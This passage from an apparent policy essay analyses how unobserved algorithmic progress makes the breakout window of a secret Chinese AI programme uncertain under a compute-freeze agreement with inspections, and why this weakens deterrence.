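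They could set the threshold well below their best estimate and look for unexplained improvements in released models. This would burden honest developers, although it need not stop people from using existing AI. A secret programme would avoid the check on released models by not releasing its models.

### A response window that nobody can observe

In Gan's model, the response window shrinks as countries install more chips, and both sides can calculate how quickly. Unseen algorithmic progress makes the window's length uncertain. Suppose American inspectors find a Chinese programme with 1% of the frozen frontier's computation, 30 months after it began. They cannot tell from counting its chips how fast its methods have been improving. If the rate is sixfold a year, the programme will match the frontier in less than a month. At threefold it will take 20 months, and at 1.5-fold almost nine years.

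This uncertainty also weakens deterrence before anyone finds the programme. Suppose a secret method would give China the lead in either 4 or 20 months, with equal probability. The average is 12 months, for which Gan's example requires about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would catch 47% of slow breakouts in time but only 12% of fast ones. Deterrence requires a 32% chance of being caught in time, so China would cheat only if it had the fast method.

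The monitoring must therefore be strong enough for the fastest method China might plausibly have. For a four-month window, that requires about 0.096 findings a month, but the countries in Gan's example would pay for at most 0.056. China could offer to show that its methods were slow, but the United States could not easily tell whether China had kept a faster one secret.
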